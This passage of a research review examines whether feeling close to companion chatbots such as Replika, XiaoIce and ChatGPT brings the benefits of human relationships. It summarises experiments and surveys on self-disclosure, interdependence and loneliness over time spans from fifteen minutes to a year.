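People tend to disclose more to a chatbot as they keep talking to it, and they seem to weigh rewards much as Altman and Taylor described. The weakest part of the prediction is that disclosure starts slowly. People can begin confiding in a chatbot at a depth that would be unusual with a new acquaintance, which leaves less room for disclosure to deepen later. It is less clear that closeness grows along with disclosure. Closeness rose over five days in the best experiment, but similar feelings did not change over ten days and four weeks in smaller ones. Replika users' attachment grew for months, but they had chosen the app themselves and may not be typical.

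The theory's picture of two people moving inwards together fits poorly. A chatbot can remember what someone said and still have nothing more personal of its own to reveal, and current models don't reliably pull back when the user does. An experiment that randomly assigned newcomers to a modern chatbot for several months, let them choose the topics, and kept measuring those who lost interest would settle much of what is still uncertain. Even a steady rise in closeness wouldn't show that people were better off, since *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found no simple overall effect on loneliness.

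## Whether closeness to a chatbot brings the benefits of a human relationship

Good close relationships support health and well-being, and feeling close is only part of the reason. Partners also share meals, do each other favours and need things from each other. Someone could therefore feel close to a chatbot and still miss much of what a human relationship provides.

### What makes a relationship close

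Relationship researchers define a relationship by interdependence, meaning that each partner's actions affect the other. In a 1983 book, Harold Kelley and colleagues called a relationship close when this influence is strong, diverse, frequent and long-lasting. The designer and the colleague would qualify if they had eaten lunch together and covered for each other's absences for years. If the colleague resigned, the designer's workload, routine and mood would all change.

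Smith and colleagues applied these criteria to chatbots in 2025, and newer systems have changed some of their answers.

**Strength.** Chatbots can influence people strongly. Some Replika users changed their habits on its advice. Users have much less influence on the chatbot. They can change what it says, memory now makes those changes last longer, and a chatbot that carries out tasks will also act on its user's wishes. But users can't make anything go better or worse for it. A chatbot loses nothing if nobody opens it for a week, whereas the colleague eats alone if the designer cancels lunch.

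**Diversity.** People talk to chatbots about science, sex, mental health and the news, but in 2025 they could do little with them besides talk. Human partners also cook, raise children and do chores together. Newer systems can talk aloud with someone on a walk. Some can book a trip or deal with a bill, but this is more like having an assistant than sharing an activity, because the chatbot has no stake in how the trip turns out. Chatbots also can't hug a user or pick up the user's family from the airport.

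Chatbots easily meet the criterion of frequent interaction. Nineteen Replika users in one survey averaged two to three hours a day. With XiaoIce, a companion chatbot from Microsoft, the average session grew from five conversational turns in the first version to 23 in the sixth. But Microsoft judges XiaoIce's success by this number, so longer sessions may reflect the chatbot's design as much as users' closeness to it.

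**Duration.** In a survey of 92 people who used companion chatbots, the relationships had lasted about six months on average. Smith and colleagues doubted that this amounted to a shared history, because users had to keep reminding their companions of basic facts such as their own names. The researchers expected the chatbots' memory to improve, and it has. But a company can still change or withdraw the partner. When Replika's developer temporarily removed erotic role-play in 2023, negative posts about the app remained more common than before for nearly a month. Former users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down, described a loss similar to a death.

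Newer chatbots therefore come closer to meeting the definition of a close relationship on diversity and duration, but influence still runs mostly in one direction. The definition identifies close relationships but doesn't predict who benefits from them, so this comparison doesn't settle whether chatbot users do.

### Having something to give

Smith and colleagues think that chatbot users miss the benefits of helping a partner. Sacrificing something for a partner can feel good and improve the relationship, and studies of human relationships have linked giving support to a lower risk of death. Healthier people have more energy to help others, which may explain part of that link. Even so, a person whose colleague confides a worry about money gains a chance to help, which a chatbot can't offer because it has no money worries.

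Developers can make a chatbot seem to need its user, and some companion apps already act as if they depend on the user coming back every day. If people only have to believe that someone needs them, a good imitation might provide some of the benefit of being needed by a person, just as people can feel cared for by a listener that doesn't care. Smith and colleagues see these features as a risk because users can feel obliged to tend to the chatbot constantly. Time spent that way helps nobody and may take the user away from people who do need them.

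### Relief after fifteen minutes

The strongest evidence that chatbots reduce loneliness comes from asking people how lonely they feel right after a conversation. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, tested a companion that ran on GPT-3. After 15 minutes with it, people's loneliness had fallen about as much as after an online chat with a person, and more than after watching videos or doing nothing.

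Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication, describes a comparison of chatbots. One instructed to be useless had no effect on loneliness, a helpful one reduced it a little, and one that was also friendly and empathetic reduced it most. As the intimacy process model would predict, the relief seems to depend on the replies and not just on having somewhere to type.

De Freitas and colleagues then had people talk to the chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week and rate their loneliness before and after each session. The sessions reduced loneliness throughout the week, with the largest effect on the first day. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) therefore says that AI companions ease *state* loneliness, which is how lonely someone feels at the time. People could get this relief every evening and still wake up as lonely as before.

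### A classmate or a supportive chatbot

Ruo-Ning Li, Dunigan Folk, Elizabeth Dunn and two colleagues looked for a more lasting effect in an experiment published in 2026. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities on the messaging app Discord for two weeks, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Some texted another first-year student chosen at random. Others chatted with Sam, an AI the researchers had designed to be an ideal supportive friend. The rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. All completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire about feelings such as being left out, before the study and on day 15.

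Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a classmate and by about 2% among those who talked to a chatbot named Sam, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). Students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in a journal, but those who talked to Sam were no less lonely by the end than those who kept a journal.

Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but did less to reduce loneliness. This challenges the idea that feeling cared for is enough. Students were more likely to respond with empathy to a classmate than to Sam, and Li suggests that this explains the difference. With a chatbot, Li says, "you never have the chance to give something back". In Li's view, giving support as well as receiving it makes people feel that they matter.

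The results fit that explanation but don't test it, because the researchers varied who the students talked to, not whether they could give support. Classmates differ from chatbots in other ways. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, and that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. A classmate could also become a real friend, and the students with human partners were the most likely to keep up the habit after the study ended. A better test would pair some students with a person who offers support but never asks for any. If they stayed as lonely as the students who talked to Sam, Li's explanation would be much more convincing.

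### Four weeks of daily conversations

The 28-day ChatGPT trial in which people became more willing to discuss personal issues with an AI also measured loneliness. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, varied the conversation topic and whether participants used text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. Neither the topic nor the format had a detectable effect on loneliness or on how much people socialised.

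On average, participants were a little less lonely by the end of the study, but they also socialised less with other people. The study can't establish whether ChatGPT caused either change, because every participant used it and people's social lives can change over a month anyway.

The trial attracted attention mainly because participants who spent more time with ChatGPT had worse outcomes, including more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it. But participants chose how long to talk, so a bad month could have caused both the loneliness and the extra use. They also averaged only about five minutes a day, which makes it less plausible that the conversations alone did much harm.

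A much larger French trial included a control group that carried on as usual. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked the other group to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. Compared with the control group, the AI group became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with life, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, gives the sample size as 12,365 and adds that the AI group spent less time with friends and family in person, even though they rated the conversations as pleasant.

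Before the trial, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, gave reasons to expect either benefit or harm. Talking to an AI might help people work through their concerns and give them the confidence to see others, or it might encourage them to brood and replace some of the time they spend with other people. The results are more consistent with the harmful effects.

This is the best evidence so far that personal conversations with AI can make people lonelier. But the comparison group had no daily task, so the cause might be daily reflection on personal matters, which could make people brood even without an AI. Li's students did not get lonelier from keeping a journal, but they wrote only one sentence a day. Fréget and colleagues also planned a trial large enough to detect differences of about 0.06 standard deviations, so an effect could be statistically clear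 and still be too small for most people to notice.

Other trials have been less discouraging. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* compared three weeks of daily chatbot conversation with three weeks of word games and found no simple overall effect on loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a six-week study in which college students with a wellness-oriented companion gained in well-being compared with students who didn't get the app. An app designed to improve well-being may affect people differently from one that mainly offers company.

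*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) compared participants who gave up AI for one day with participants who gave it up for 14. Loneliness fell more in the 14-day group (p = .028). That group also reported more social interactions each day, and the difference in interactions grew over the two weeks. People also use AI for work and entertainment, so the result is not specific to companionship. For example, someone who can't ask a chatbot about a spreadsheet may have to ask a colleague, which can lead to a longer conversation.

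### A year of ordinary use

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Participants used chatbots as much or as little as they liked. The researchers measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation and with a broader, more stable measure of social connection.

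The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* reports that people who felt more isolated went on to use chatbots more for company, and that those who increased their use felt more isolated four months later. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected also predicted more chatbot use, but using chatbots more did not predict a significant loss of connection.

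Repeated surveys are more informative than a single one because they show which change came first. If the only link were that lonely people turned to chatbots, greater use wouldn't predict a later rise in loneliness. But something else may well affect both. Suppose the designer moves to a new city, starts talking to a chatbot in the first week, and misses old friends more each month. Chatbot use would then predict later loneliness even if the chatbot had no effect or made the move slightly easier. In comments to 404 Media, Folk similarly cautioned against calling the pattern a "spiral" because other changes in people's lives could cause both the chatbot use and the loneliness.

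Dunn thinks the two measures gave different results because the broader one reflects a settled view of oneself, which a few months of chatbot use would hardly change. The link with isolation could also be partly due to chance, since it relies on one question and the analyses were exploratory. The French trial makes chance less likely, because loneliness also rose there when researchers assigned the conversations at random.

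### How relief and loneliness fit together

| Study | Time span | Comparison | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes | Online chat with a person, videos, or nothing | Fell as much as with a person, and more than with videos or nothing |
| Li and colleagues | Two weeks | Texting a classmate, or a journal | Fell less than with a classmate, and no more than with a journal |
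| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | Three weeks | Word games | No simple overall effect |
| The MIT and OpenAI trial | Four weeks | Other ways of using ChatGPT | No detectable difference between them |
| Fréget and colleagues | Four weeks | Life as usual | Rose |
| Folk and Dunn | One year | None assigned | More use predicted more isolation, but no significant loss of connection |

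The results get less favourable as the studies get longer. Relief in the moment could even cause some of the later loneliness, if it removes people's motivation to look for company. A lonely designer might ring a friend, but may not feel the need after a pleasant half-hour with a chatbot. Folk calls AI companions "social junk food" because they satisfy people briefly but get in the way of more lasting fulfilment. The extra dinners alone in the French trial fit this account. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) also links sustained AI companionship to less interaction with people and, through that, to lower well-being.

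The comparison group matters as much as the time span. The 15-minute experiments compared a chatbot with a video, a stranger online or doing nothing, so participants didn't give up time with friends to take part. The French participants gave up some of their ordinary activities, which for many included time with friends and family. A chatbot can therefore be better than doing nothing but still worse than the activities it replaces. Li's students may have avoided harm because a few messages a day to Sam left them plenty of time for the people around them.

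People also differ in what they want from a chatbot. Smith and colleagues observe that studies of existing users tend to reach positive conclusions, while people assigned to a chatbot by researchers tend to lose interest quickly. In one survey, 101 Replika users reported feeling closer to Replika than to a close friend, though not closer than to a close family member. Surveys like this have the same self-selection problem as the early Replika studies. Randomized trials, by contrast, include many people who would never have chosen a companion, so they may miss the benefits for those who would.

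Using a chatbot can also encourage contact with other people. In another 2026 experiment from Dunn's group, which the Association for Psychological Science also describes, participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have with someone. Half of them prepared for it with an AI, and the rest talked to an AI about something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the real conversation. The French participants, by contrast, talked to the chatbot about their lives and then saw less of their friends.

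### When the alternative is no conversation

Most of these studies compare a chatbot with some kind of social life, which not everyone has. Smith and colleagues think chatbot companions could be a promising alternative to isolation for people such as isolated older adults and long-term hospital patients. Li's team cautions that the students in their study had many chances to meet others, so a chatbot might be more valuable to someone more isolated. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else.

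Few studies have tested whether closeness to a chatbot gives isolated people the benefits of a human relationship. In New York, nearly 1,000 older adults talked to an AI chatbot in a pilot programme that reported a decline in loneliness, according to Osmonbekov. Nancy Berlinger, a bioethicist at the Hastings Center, said such relief can't replace relationships, "but it's not nothing". However, people may join such a programme when they feel especially lonely, and many would feel somewhat better a few months later without it. To show that the chatbot helped, researchers would also need to follow similar people who didn't have one.

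Surveys give some reason to worry about the same group. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) adds to the results of *The Rise of AI Companions*, reporting that well-being was lower among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. *Self-Expansion Through AI* warns that heavy, dependent use can worsen loneliness, particularly for people who already lack human support. Here too, the loneliness or low well-being may have come before the chatbot use. Dunn says it is still unknown whether chatbots help severely lonely people, and calls the question urgent.

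A good trial would randomly assign isolated people to a chatbot, to regular contact with a volunteer, or to neither, and follow them for many months. It would need the volunteer group because Li's experiment, in which a daily text from a stranger helped first-year students, suggests that even simple human contact can help. If a volunteer would do more good, the fact that a chatbot is better than nothing would be a weak reason to offer isolated people only a chatbot. But volunteers are scarce and can't be available at all hours, so a chatbot might still be worth having between their calls.

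An older study shows how technology can help isolated people by putting them in touch with others. *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes 34 people over 50 who lived alone and received an Amazon Echo, a device for talking to the voice assistant Alexa. The researchers asked them to use it for at least half an hour a day. Loneliness fell slightly over three months, and fell more among those whose device had a screen for video calls. One of them, a man in his sixties with mild cognitive impairment, used his to call a niece he hadn't seen for a long time.
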